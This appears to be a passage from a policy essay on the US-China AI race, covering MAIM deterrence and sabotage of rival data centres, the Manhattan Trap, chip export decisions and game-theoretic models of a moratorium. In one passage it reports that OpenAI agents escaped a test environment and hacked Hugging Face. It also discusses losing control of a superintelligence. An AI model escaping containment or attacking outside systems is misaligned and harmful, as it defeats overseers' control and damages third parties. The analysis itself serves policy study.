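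Rivals would have a reason to intervene whether or not they expected the project's owner to keep control of a superintelligence. The owner might use it to dominate them, or might lose control of it and leave everyone under threat. This makes action more likely than fear of a DSA alone would. Suppose a government sees a 0.25 chance that its rival gains a DSA and a separate 0.2 chance that the rival builds an equally disastrous AI that nobody controls. The total, 0.45, is above the threshold in the first example, although neither risk alone would reach it.

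Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks in order of severity:

1. Spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly spoil training runs, or make chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons, or delete code.
4. Attack the same places with physical weapons.
5. Attack many data centres at once, or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

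They think the physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. Their model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Training runs are hard to predict and often go wrong without interference, so a developer might not notice sabotage. States do target data centres in ordinary wars, however. The *South China Morning Post* reported that Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

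Data centres would be difficult to defend. No one can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it once it was built.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to keep the standoff stable. They want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, to build large data centres far from cities, and to accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. AI systems might do some of the inspecting, since they could check code on site and report only whether it complied. States should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in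 1972 to limit missile defences. The standoff is meant to give states time to improve verification, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect it to last for decades.

### Objections to MAIM

One objection is that the threat to attack isn't believable. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he also doubts that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it.

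Cyberattacks partly avoid the problem of too many targets, but they would have to keep succeeding. A developer can store copies of a model in many places, so wrecking a data centre does not destroy the AI that ran there. Attacks also achieve less as software improves. A project whose software has become ten times as efficient can lose nine-tenths of its chips and still do as much research as it did before the improvement. An attacker who wanted to stop a software intelligence explosion would therefore have to act early, when the evidence of danger was weakest.

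Mazarr also sees no obvious threshold that should trigger an attack, and doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A training run for a dangerous system may look much like any other. Declaring an exact red line would reduce the confusion, but Mueller notes that it would also let a rival safely go right up to the line, when a vaguer threat might have kept it further away.

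Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM could lead to escalation. Mutual assured destruction depends on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first, usually on ambiguous evidence. Each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and might mistake an ordinary data centre failure for an attack. The victim of a real attack would also struggle to respond in proportion. Mueller points out that a state that is losing the AI race might happily give up its own AI industry if the leader lost its more valuable one. To deter such a state, the leader would have to threaten something worse than damage to the state's AI industry, which would bring both closer to a general war.

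Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that nobody needs to attack if nobody makes a bid for dominance. That depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as a bid, and companies have commercial reasons to keep building more capable AI whatever their government intends. MAIM seems fairly convincing as a prediction that states will spy on and interfere with each other's AI projects, but much less convincing as a way to keep the peace, at least until states can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

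### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman direct their argument at people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. Those people assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and examine what would follow.

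A rival that understood the stakes would regard the American project as a threat to its existence. It might judge that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, was less dangerous than letting the project finish. The United States could avoid this risk if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win. Katzke and Futerman reject all three possibilities because the first contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, a project on this scale would be very hard to hide, and the United States might lose a race that its rivals expect to win.

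A state that avoided war would still have to keep control of the superintelligence. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner, and racing leaves less time to make it safe. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably undermine the liberal democracy that the project was meant to protect. As an illustration, a state with a 70% chance of getting past each of these three dangers would have only a 34% chance of getting past all three.

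They conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too. Many people instead think of an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In the table, 4 is the best outcome for a state and 1 is the worst.

| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
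|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 3 | 4 |
| Both states race | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 1 | 1 |

If these scores measure how much a state values each outcome, then in the trust dilemma it should hold back whenever it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma it should race even if it is certain that the rival will hold back. The two games differ only in whether the state prefers racing alone to mutual restraint. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be easy to control and that China would not attack will see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who takes the three dangers seriously will see a trust dilemma. In RAND's mathematical model of the race to AGI, the choice similarly depends on how a state weighs the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks.

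If China doesn't understand superintelligence well enough to attack, as one might object to Katzke and Futerman, it is probably not racing to build it either, so the United States has less reason to hurry. The objection is stronger if Chinese leaders are only beginning to understand superintelligence, since the United States might then hope to finish before they do, though it would be gambling that they learn slowly.

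A better objection is that the argument shows that racing is dangerous but not that holding back is safe. If the rival will race anyway, racing is still the better choice in both columns of the table. The case for restraint therefore depends on whether each state can verify that the other is holding back, and experts disagree about that. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would have few links to the rest of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection that includes Fearon's chapter, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that its military and civilian uses look alike, and that any inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would expose military and commercial secrets.

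Vaynman and Volpe's view fits present conditions better, because the leading American companies build their most capable AI with the same staff and many of the same chips that they use for their products. Katzke and Futerman's view would fit a dedicated government project at a remote site, which is roughly what advocates of a new Manhattan Project have in mind.

### The dispute over strikes on data centres

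The possibility of an American attack was briefly in the news in early September 2026. A week earlier, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* had recommended that the US government run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. This was one of nine recommendations in the summary, which also urged diplomatic channels with China about AI.

Press coverage of the study focused mostly on military strikes. The *South China Morning Post* ran the headline "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first", and the blogger ludditus, in *Quick Luddite Notes*, took this to mean that someone wanted to start another war. An AI-generated entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes the study as suggesting strikes and calls the recommendation widely criticised.

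The coverage had some basis. According to the *South China Morning Post*, Jacob Stokes, who wrote the study, listed strikes among the options the government should consider, along with diplomacy, espionage and cyberattacks. He also wanted officials to work out what intelligence would justify such measures and how likely a strike would be to start a general war. Those are $q$ and $W$ in the formula, and estimating them honestly might well persuade officials that a strike was a terrible idea.

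Proposing that a government study an attack is very different from proposing an attack, but the difference may not reassure Chinese officials much. They might reasonably expect the Pentagon not to rule out strikes until it knew whether they would work. If China responded by hiding or dispersing its data centres, American analysts would know less about Chinese AI and might become more afraid of it.

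CNAS divides the future competition into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is close to it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. According to the theory of preventive war, the two middle phases are the most dangerous, and Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies suggests that the danger is greatest in the third. CNAS adds that the phases might blur together if AGI's arrival is not a distinct event and outsiders cannot observe it.

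### Why leaders might hold back

Rendall and colleagues expect that many leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a leader who puts $q$ near zero won't attack over it. Mazarr writes that neither the American nor the Chinese government yet seems to expect sudden defeat. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as inventing it.

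China might prefer the United States to reach AGI first. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy, in which China would let American companies do the expensive work, steal or copy the results, and then put them to better use. Sabotaging those companies would leave China with less to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI owned by a private company.

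The lack of a visible threshold could also encourage patience. The formula compares attacking now with never attacking, but a government can usually wait and learn more. Suppose $q$ is 0.5, the other values are unchanged, and waiting a year would reveal for certain whether the rival was about to gain a DSA. Attacking now has an expected benefit of 5 (the 25 of expected loss it prevents, minus the 20 lost in the war itself). Waiting, and then attacking only if the danger is real, has an expected benefit of 15, because half the time the government avoids an unnecessary war. Waiting remains better unless the strike's chance of success would fall below 0.3 in the meantime.

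Waiting would be worst in a software intelligence explosion. The rival's progress would be hard to see, so a state that waited a year might learn little, and every improvement in the rival's software would make a later strike less effective. Mazarr considers such a sudden change unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one country could dominate. Current AI is brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at open-ended research, which supports his view that progress will be uneven across fields. But the speed of progress in 2026 makes it harder to rely on the change being gradual.

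Sarah Kreps, whose chapter opens the same collection as Fearon's, thinks a long period of ambiguity would be more dangerous than AGI itself, because states would have to guess what their rivals could do. In her view, a faster and more open race might be safer, since everyone would know how they compared with their rivals. Her argument depends on openness, but the states racing hardest have the strongest reasons to keep secrets. Miles Brundage replies in the next chapter that speed makes companies and countries careless, and warns that a state whose rival seemed close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first.

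Ambiguity probably makes a deliberate war less likely, because leaders dislike taking huge risks on weak evidence. It protects much less against covert sabotage, which requires less certainty, or against a crisis over something else. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely and worries more about a tense confrontation in which each side fears the other is about to attack. In a war over Taiwan, for instance, either side might hit the other's data centres simply to weaken it.

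### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Proposals to lower the risk address different parts of the decision to attack. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and back the promise with transparency about their own plans. He also wants each to collect better intelligence, to keep investing so that it doesn't fall far behind, and above all to make its society and its AI industry hard to cripple. He calls the result a "Resilient Equilibrium". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience. Their strategy aims to avoid a disaster during the race and keep the government's options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

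Resilience is attractive because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. If a country spreads its AI over many well-protected sites, a strike is less likely to work, so a rival would have to be much more frightened before it attacked. Protecting a data centre also adds little to a country's ability to invade its neighbours. The main drawback is cost, because companies would have to pay for duplicate facilities and tighter security. They may also resist measures that slow them down.

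This advice contradicts MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable so that no state can finish a bid for dominance, and they warn that even a rumour of fortification could cause alarm. Mazarr and Mueller want data centres to be able to survive an attack so that nobody tries one. Resilience, once in place, is the better policy for a government that mainly fears war, but vulnerability has value for one that mainly fears an uncontrolled superintelligence. Hardening also takes years, and a rival that saw it begin might conclude that it would soon lose its last chance to attack.

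Assurance, the subject of Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint*, is meant to make the rival less afraid of losing. Mueller mentions possible measures including technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies and arrangements that let rivals see what the United States is doing. Even a group of allies that excluded China might reassure Beijing a little, if Beijing expected the other members to restrain Washington.

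Every such promise faces the commitment problem, because a state that gained a DSA could break its word. Mueller therefore expects rewards to work best when the benefits continue as long as both sides behave well and the agreement gives neither much reason to cheat. He also warns that reputations change slowly. Foreign governments will notice whatever fits their suspicions, and they will trust actions more than words. An American president who promised restraint while American companies advertised their race to superintelligence would probably not convince Beijing.

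Some measures do little harm even if they fail. A government that can quickly identify who carried out a cyberattack is less likely to retaliate against the wrong country, and its rivals are less likely to think they can attack in secret. Regular talks about dangers both countries face, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, would at least give officials someone to call in the other government.

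### The dilemma of informing leaders

If the danger comes from what leaders believe, warning them about powerful AI could increase it. Clark calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy. They can explain to politicians how much AI might change the world, or mostly keep quiet and hope that powerful AI turns out to be stabilising. Most people would choose to explain, but RAND's findings suggest that leaders who are convinced AGI will be decisive are the most likely to attack.

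Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its military if its rival is already insecure. He admits that the US government has limited influence over this. AI companies and their leaders get much more attention, and they can raise more money by calling their technology world-changing. Staying silent would therefore leave politicians to learn about superintelligence from these companies and leaders, who have the strongest reasons to exaggerate it.

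Leaders' ignorance about superintelligence is also a poor long-term defence against war. A government that had dismissed the idea for years might change its mind within a week of an alarming demonstration, with no plan, no contacts in the rival's government and no time to check its advisers' claims. Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation requires leaders who understand the risks of war and loss of control as well as the possible military advantage. A leader who has heard only that the winner of the race will dominate the world has a reason to race or attack, but learning why nuclear forces are so hard to disarm and how little a strike on data centres might achieve would add several reasons to wait.

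## How do changing expectations alter government policy?

American officials under President Biden increasingly expected the first country with AGI to gain lasting dominance, and they tried to keep the best AI chips out of China. Several of President Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and his administration has let Nvidia sell China chips that Biden's rules had banned. Different expectations about AI's ceiling could explain this change, but fear of hacking and the wish to sell American products explain many decisions since 2025 at least as well as any belief about a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

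### Chip exports and the Sacks statement

Biden restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas later became popular in Washington: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In January 2025, Axios reporters who had interviewed Biden's senior officials wrote that every move on AI aimed to stop China from getting there first. Some of the people behind the original controls had worried about very powerful AI for years. But the wider alarm about AGI came after the controls began, so it better explains why Biden kept tightening them than why he introduced them.

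Many of the people who spread these ideas stood to gain government contracts or lighter regulation. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Trump still described AI development as a race, but he changed what counted as winning. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The administration hoped to win by getting as much of the world as possible to use American technology.

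In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints his full statement. In the rapid-takeoff story, as he described it, the best model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. Sacks was glad that five American companies were competing, because this kept any one of them from controlling everything. He also admitted that "this could change", a caveat that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quoted prominently.

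Sacks's observations showed that no takeoff had happened yet, but they were poor evidence that none was coming, because the takeoff argument starts from AI that can do most AI research, and no model in 2025 could. Until one can, rival companies should be expected to have similar models, whether an intelligence explosion or a plateau follows. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further than Sacks and called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", but similar scores among rival models could not disprove it.

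The administration's chip decisions fit this outlook, but the outlook may not have caused them. In July 2025, a month before Sacks's statement, the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a deliberately weakened chip. In August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a Chinese news article, still described the H200 in June 2026 as a rare exemption from strict controls on the most advanced AI chips.

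Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. This makes sense if AI levels off, since market share would then matter more than a lead of a few months, but much less sense if the country with the most chips will soon be able to run the most AI researchers. Most likely, doubts about a takeoff removed the main objection to chip sales that the administration already wanted for commercial reasons.

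### Mythos, talks with China and the June restrictions

In April 2026, Anthropic held back its model Mythos Preview, which could find more than 10,000 flaws in software that people had believed to be highly secure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites a report that Anthropic also placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. Because a model that can break into protected networks is dangerous even if no better one follows, Mythos gave security officials an urgent reason to care about AI without settling where its capability ceiling lies.

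Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and, as CNAS notes, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries should work together on AI's development and governance. In a speech on 23 June, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and one of the main people in charge of American AI policy, said that China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead, so the United States had to stay ahead.

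In the same speech, Bessent named a Chinese lead as the biggest risk from AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He also listed AI with quantum computing, shipbuilding and critical minerals as fields in which the country must lead. Nobody expects shipbuilding to bring complete world domination, so he may not have meant that AI would bring a DSA. His argument also works without one, since a lead in any important technology is useful in negotiations.

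In June, a US executive order set up what it called a voluntary framework, under which companies could give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic had released Mythos publicly with some safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic had to withdraw both until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims one.

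The Commerce Department did not explain its security concerns. Anthropic had published *When AI builds itself* eight days earlier, so fear of an intelligence explosion may have played some part. But fear of hacking is a better explanation, because these measures control who can use a finished model and when. An intelligence explosion would happen inside a company before it released anything, so a government that feared one would mainly want to know how much of the company's research its AI was already doing.

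### The September calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the improvement of the best models. He wanted to give safety research time to catch up, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon supported the proposal.

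Martin lists several causes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that people were trying to use Claude for research that could help them build biological weapons. A former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed. These fears of misuse and loss of control would be just as reasonable if China had no AI industry.

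Martin thinks the companies proposed a slowdown instead of a halt partly because people in the industry assume that if someone can build a technology, someone eventually will. Each company also feared that its rivals would exploit any restraint it showed. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. AI stocks fell after the announcements.

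Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown on 13 September. He blamed "negative forces" for exaggerated warnings (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026) and told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Garekar (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026) expected no help from a divided Congress and thought major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

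Bessent had come closest to describing a DSA a few days earlier, when he said at an event on 8 September that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). He included America's $1.5 trillion defence budget and its planned missile shield among the things that would no longer matter. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment summarises Bessent's view as a fear that a superintelligent China could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan adds that nuclear security experts find this very hard to accept.

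Bessent was answering a question about local opposition to data centres when he said that nothing else would matter if the US lost to China on AI, according to 华侨网's *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* (2026), an article in a Chinese-language newspaper. He may sincerely believe this, but an official who wants people to accept data centres has a good reason to make losing the race sound as bad as possible. The administration also allows H200 chips to be sold to China, which it would be unlikely to do if it were sure that AI would soon let one country dominate the world.

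Expectations of a decisive strategic advantage have probably influenced what Trump's officials say about AI more than what they do. Those expectations help explain why the administration wants data centres so badly and dislikes regulation, though it would have commercial reasons for both. The June restrictions make sense as a response to what AI could already do.

### What Beijing expects

Many Americans argue that the United States can't slow down because China won't, so American policy depends partly on what Chinese leaders expect. CNAS considered four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concluded that a mixture of all four fits best. Some of this mixture is visible in public, where the government's plans differ from the ambitions of Chinese AI companies.

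China's official plans are mostly about using AI. In April 2025, a Politburo study session on AI called for an "application-oriented approach", according to AEI's *China's AI Strategy*. Transformer notes that the government's AI+ plan, which aims to spread AI through 90% of the economy by 2030, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan that Beijing released in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous one, and has a full chapter on computing power. Its only commitment on AGI is to "explore development paths". Kyle Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

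The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* interprets the same policies very differently. It notes that Beijing and several provinces have included AGI in local programmes since 2020, and it finds targets linked to AGI in the AI+ plan. In this view, Chinese leaders want both breakthroughs and widespread use, and expect each to help the other. Transformer and Jamestown could both be right about the AI+ plan, since a target for better general models may help China to reach AGI without using the term. The policies are harder to interpret because the Chinese term for AGI also means "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that outperforms everyone.

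Security officials in Beijing worry about AI, but largely for domestic reasons. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's main spy agency, warned in September about "cognitive warfare against China" and threats to the country's political and ideological security. The population is shrinking and youth unemployment is 19%, so leaders have strong reasons to want robots and tight control of what AI tells people, whether or not they expect a decisive strategic advantage.

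Chinese companies are more ambitious. A leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors in May 2026 shows that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is committed to building AGI. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI model, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the field's most important trend in the coming year. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, notes that she was speaking at a major state-backed technology event to an audience that included senior policymakers. Chinese researchers have also begun publishing papers about "L5" AI, which would manage its own improvement without people.

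Martin Chorzempa, an economist in Thompson's survey of experts, thinks Chinese companies take recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people realise, though he calls this an unusual opinion. He also says they see themselves as fast followers that can let American companies solve the hard safety problems and then use the solutions. Chinese companies also spend less than American ones. Alibaba's chief executive announced more than $53 billion of investment along with a plan for superintelligence, whereas four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

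If the Chinese government expected the first superintelligence to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, it would probably gather the country's scarce chips into one project. According to Transformer, it has made no concerted move to do this. That is fairly good evidence that Chinese leaders don't secretly expect such an advantage, because a shortage of chips makes pooling them more useful. But companies could start a joint project without the government, and Chinese leaders might change their minds quickly if a Chinese company or an American rival made a sudden breakthrough.

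China's resources may also have shaped what its experts expect. Zilan Qian, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI developing slowly through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion of software. China has many robots and few advanced chips, while the United States has many advanced chips and few robots. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) confirms that China supports AI in robots and drones partly as a route to AGI. If each country expects AGI to come from whatever it already does well, its expectations are partly a result of its policies, and it might fail to recognise what the other is building.

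China's most concrete recent measures were part of an ordinary trade dispute. In June 2026, after the Pentagon classified several Chinese technology companies as linked to the military, China barred 46 American companies from government procurement. It also restricted exports to ten American entities, including two rare-earth companies. These measures are evidence of China's bargaining power over minerals, but they reveal very little about what it expects AI to become.

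### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman think the American government should stop relying on a single prediction. They ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for a "bounded and jagged" form that is brilliant at some things and poor at others, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the best AI. The possible answers to these three questions combine into eight worlds.

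| World | AI's path | Copying | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Get there first and keep the technology secure |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use a large lead responsibly and reassure others |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare for many actors to have superintelligence |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
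| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund long-term research and adopt AI quickly |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into broad prosperity |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems faster than China spreads its own |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American systems the global default |

The case for a crash programme depends most on how capable AI can become. A new Manhattan Project might be justified in World 1, but it would be a waste in all four bounded worlds. Superintelligence is also possible in World 3, but there the project would bring little security because rivals would quickly copy whatever it built.

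The case for export controls depends at least as much on how easy copying is as on the capability ceiling. Sullivan and Feldman would make controls as strict as possible in World 1 and keep them in World 5. In World 3, the right policy depends on why copying is easy. If China has good chips of its own, chip controls are useless, but if it relies on stealing models or imitating their answers, controls still slow it down. In World 7, controls might backfire, because China would get around them while American companies lost customers. Sacks's evidence that leading models were similar in 2025 was therefore more relevant to copying than to the ceiling, and it could have supported selling chips in World 7 or hurrying to build defences in World 3.

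The choice between secrecy and openness also reverses. In World 1 the government would very closely guard model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, but in World 7 it might do better to publish or widely license safe versions of American models.

An agreement with China to hold back would be useful but fragile in World 1, since either side could gain a great deal by breaking it. It might be easier in World 3, where both countries would fear terrorists and rogue states getting superintelligence. In World 2 the United States could slow down by itself.

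Other policies are useful under nearly any assumption about AI's capability ceiling. They include building enough power stations and data centres, funding basic research, attracting talented people, improving manufacturing and robotics, working with allies, and preparing for accidents and misuse. The ceiling affects how much to spend on each policy, but not whether to pursue it.

Sullivan and Feldman recommend that the government choose the most likely world as a base case and test each policy against it. They say it should then look for policies that also work in the most dangerous worlds, and prefer those it could reverse. The government should also prepare a plan for each world, they argue, and the National Security Council should test American policy against the different worlds. They want intelligence agencies to track how fast the best AI improves, how quickly others copy it and where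 China invests.

The Trump administration looks inconsistent under this scheme, because its sales of the H200 suit World 7 while Bessent's warnings describe World 1. A government could combine policies for different worlds as a hedge, but selling powerful chips is a bad hedge against World 1, because the government can't take them back if it turns out to be wrong.

The scheme has weaknesses. It gives no probabilities, and one world can turn into another. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, which would turn World 2 into World 1. They discuss loss of control within some of the worlds, but would add to the scheme the question of whether superintelligence is beneficial or dangerous only once it was clearly within reach. That seems late, because getting there first in World 1 is a disaster if nobody can control a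 superintelligence, and a government needs to consider this before it starts a crash programme.

### Preparing without knowing the ceiling

In RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, Frelinger and Mueller try to find a policy that works whatever course AI takes. Their starting concern is that states will race because they expect the first one with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make the AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter the new weapons and tactics that a rival's AI might produce. They take the idea from the Cold War, when certain strategic developments made the nuclear rivalry more stable.

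In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Jackson (2026) makes an economic argument for resilience. A country's long-run gain from AI is the benefits minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are a normal feature of complex technological systems. A country that is better prepared for them can use AI with fewer setbacks, so it may do better than a rival with slightly cleverer AI.

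The argument for resilience is strong if AI capabilities plateau and countries use similar AI for decades. Resilience is also useful if superintelligence spreads easily. It helps least if one country gets so far ahead that no defence works, though even then a resilient country might hold out longer, and its rival would be less certain of winning. A fast enough intelligence explosion would also leave too little time to prepare.

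### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

The game-theoretic model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* shows when a moratorium on superintelligence is in states' own interests, despite the incentive to cheat. In the model, each of two states either races or pauses, and pausing makes its AI completely safe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence. The paper bases the 15% on surveys of AI researchers.

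A safe victory is worth 1 to a state. If its rival wins safely, the state gets $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage, and a loss of control costs both states $C$. Let $P$ be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, $s$ the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), and $\sigma$ the uncertainty about who would win. If the rival pauses, pausing is at least as good as racing when

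$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)(1-P) - 1, \qquad B = \frac{1-s}{\sigma}$$

If the rival races, the condition is

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{B}-1\right)(1-P) - 1$$

The table applies these formulas to several cases. The winner takes everything ($W=1$) and $\sigma$ is 0.1 unless the table gives another value.

| Case | Lowest $C$ for pausing if the rival pauses | Lowest $C$ for pausing even if the rival races |
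|---|---|---|
| Two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, smaller winner's advantage ($W=0.7$) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, more uncertainty ($\sigma=0.2$) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| A leader with a 90% chance of winning | 0 | 1.0 |
| A follower with a 10% chance of winning | 3.7 | 16.8 |

For two equal states, the best policy depends on $C$, the gap in value between losing the race and losing control, divided by the gap between winning and losing the race. When $C$ is below 1.6, both states race. When it is between 1.6 and 8.9, each does best to pause if it expects the other to pause, so a moratorium can last if they trust each other. Above 8.9, a state does best to pause whatever its rival does.

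A large lead creates a different problem. If $C$ is 2, the leader in the table prefers to pause even if its rival races, since it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe. But the follower races, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. The United States might therefore want a moratorium that China would break, and the roles would be reversed if China took the lead.

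Expectations of a DSA work against a moratorium by raising $W$, while fear of losing control favours one by raising $C$. Someone who expects a low ceiling should lower both, and would probably consider 15% too high an estimate of the chance of losing control. If that chance is only 2%, the first threshold for two equal states rises from 1.6 to 3.5, and the follower's case is worse still. A country that doubts superintelligence is possible may therefore be no easier to persuade than one desperate to build it.

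The model's most important limitation is its assumption that if both states pause, one of them still wins and gets a perfectly safe superintelligence. Nobody loses anything from delay or has to give up superintelligence for good. The result therefore supports a joint slowdown of the kind Amodei proposed more directly than it supports a long ban. The model also has only one round, so neither state can respond to what the other does, and it leaves out the difficulty of checking whether a rival has paused.

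The paper argues that leaders' estimates of $C$ are rising. Its evidence includes polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe, and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. He has since dismissed the danger, while the heads of the leading companies have publicly raised their estimates of it. Public concern can therefore grow for years without changing the decision-maker's estimate.

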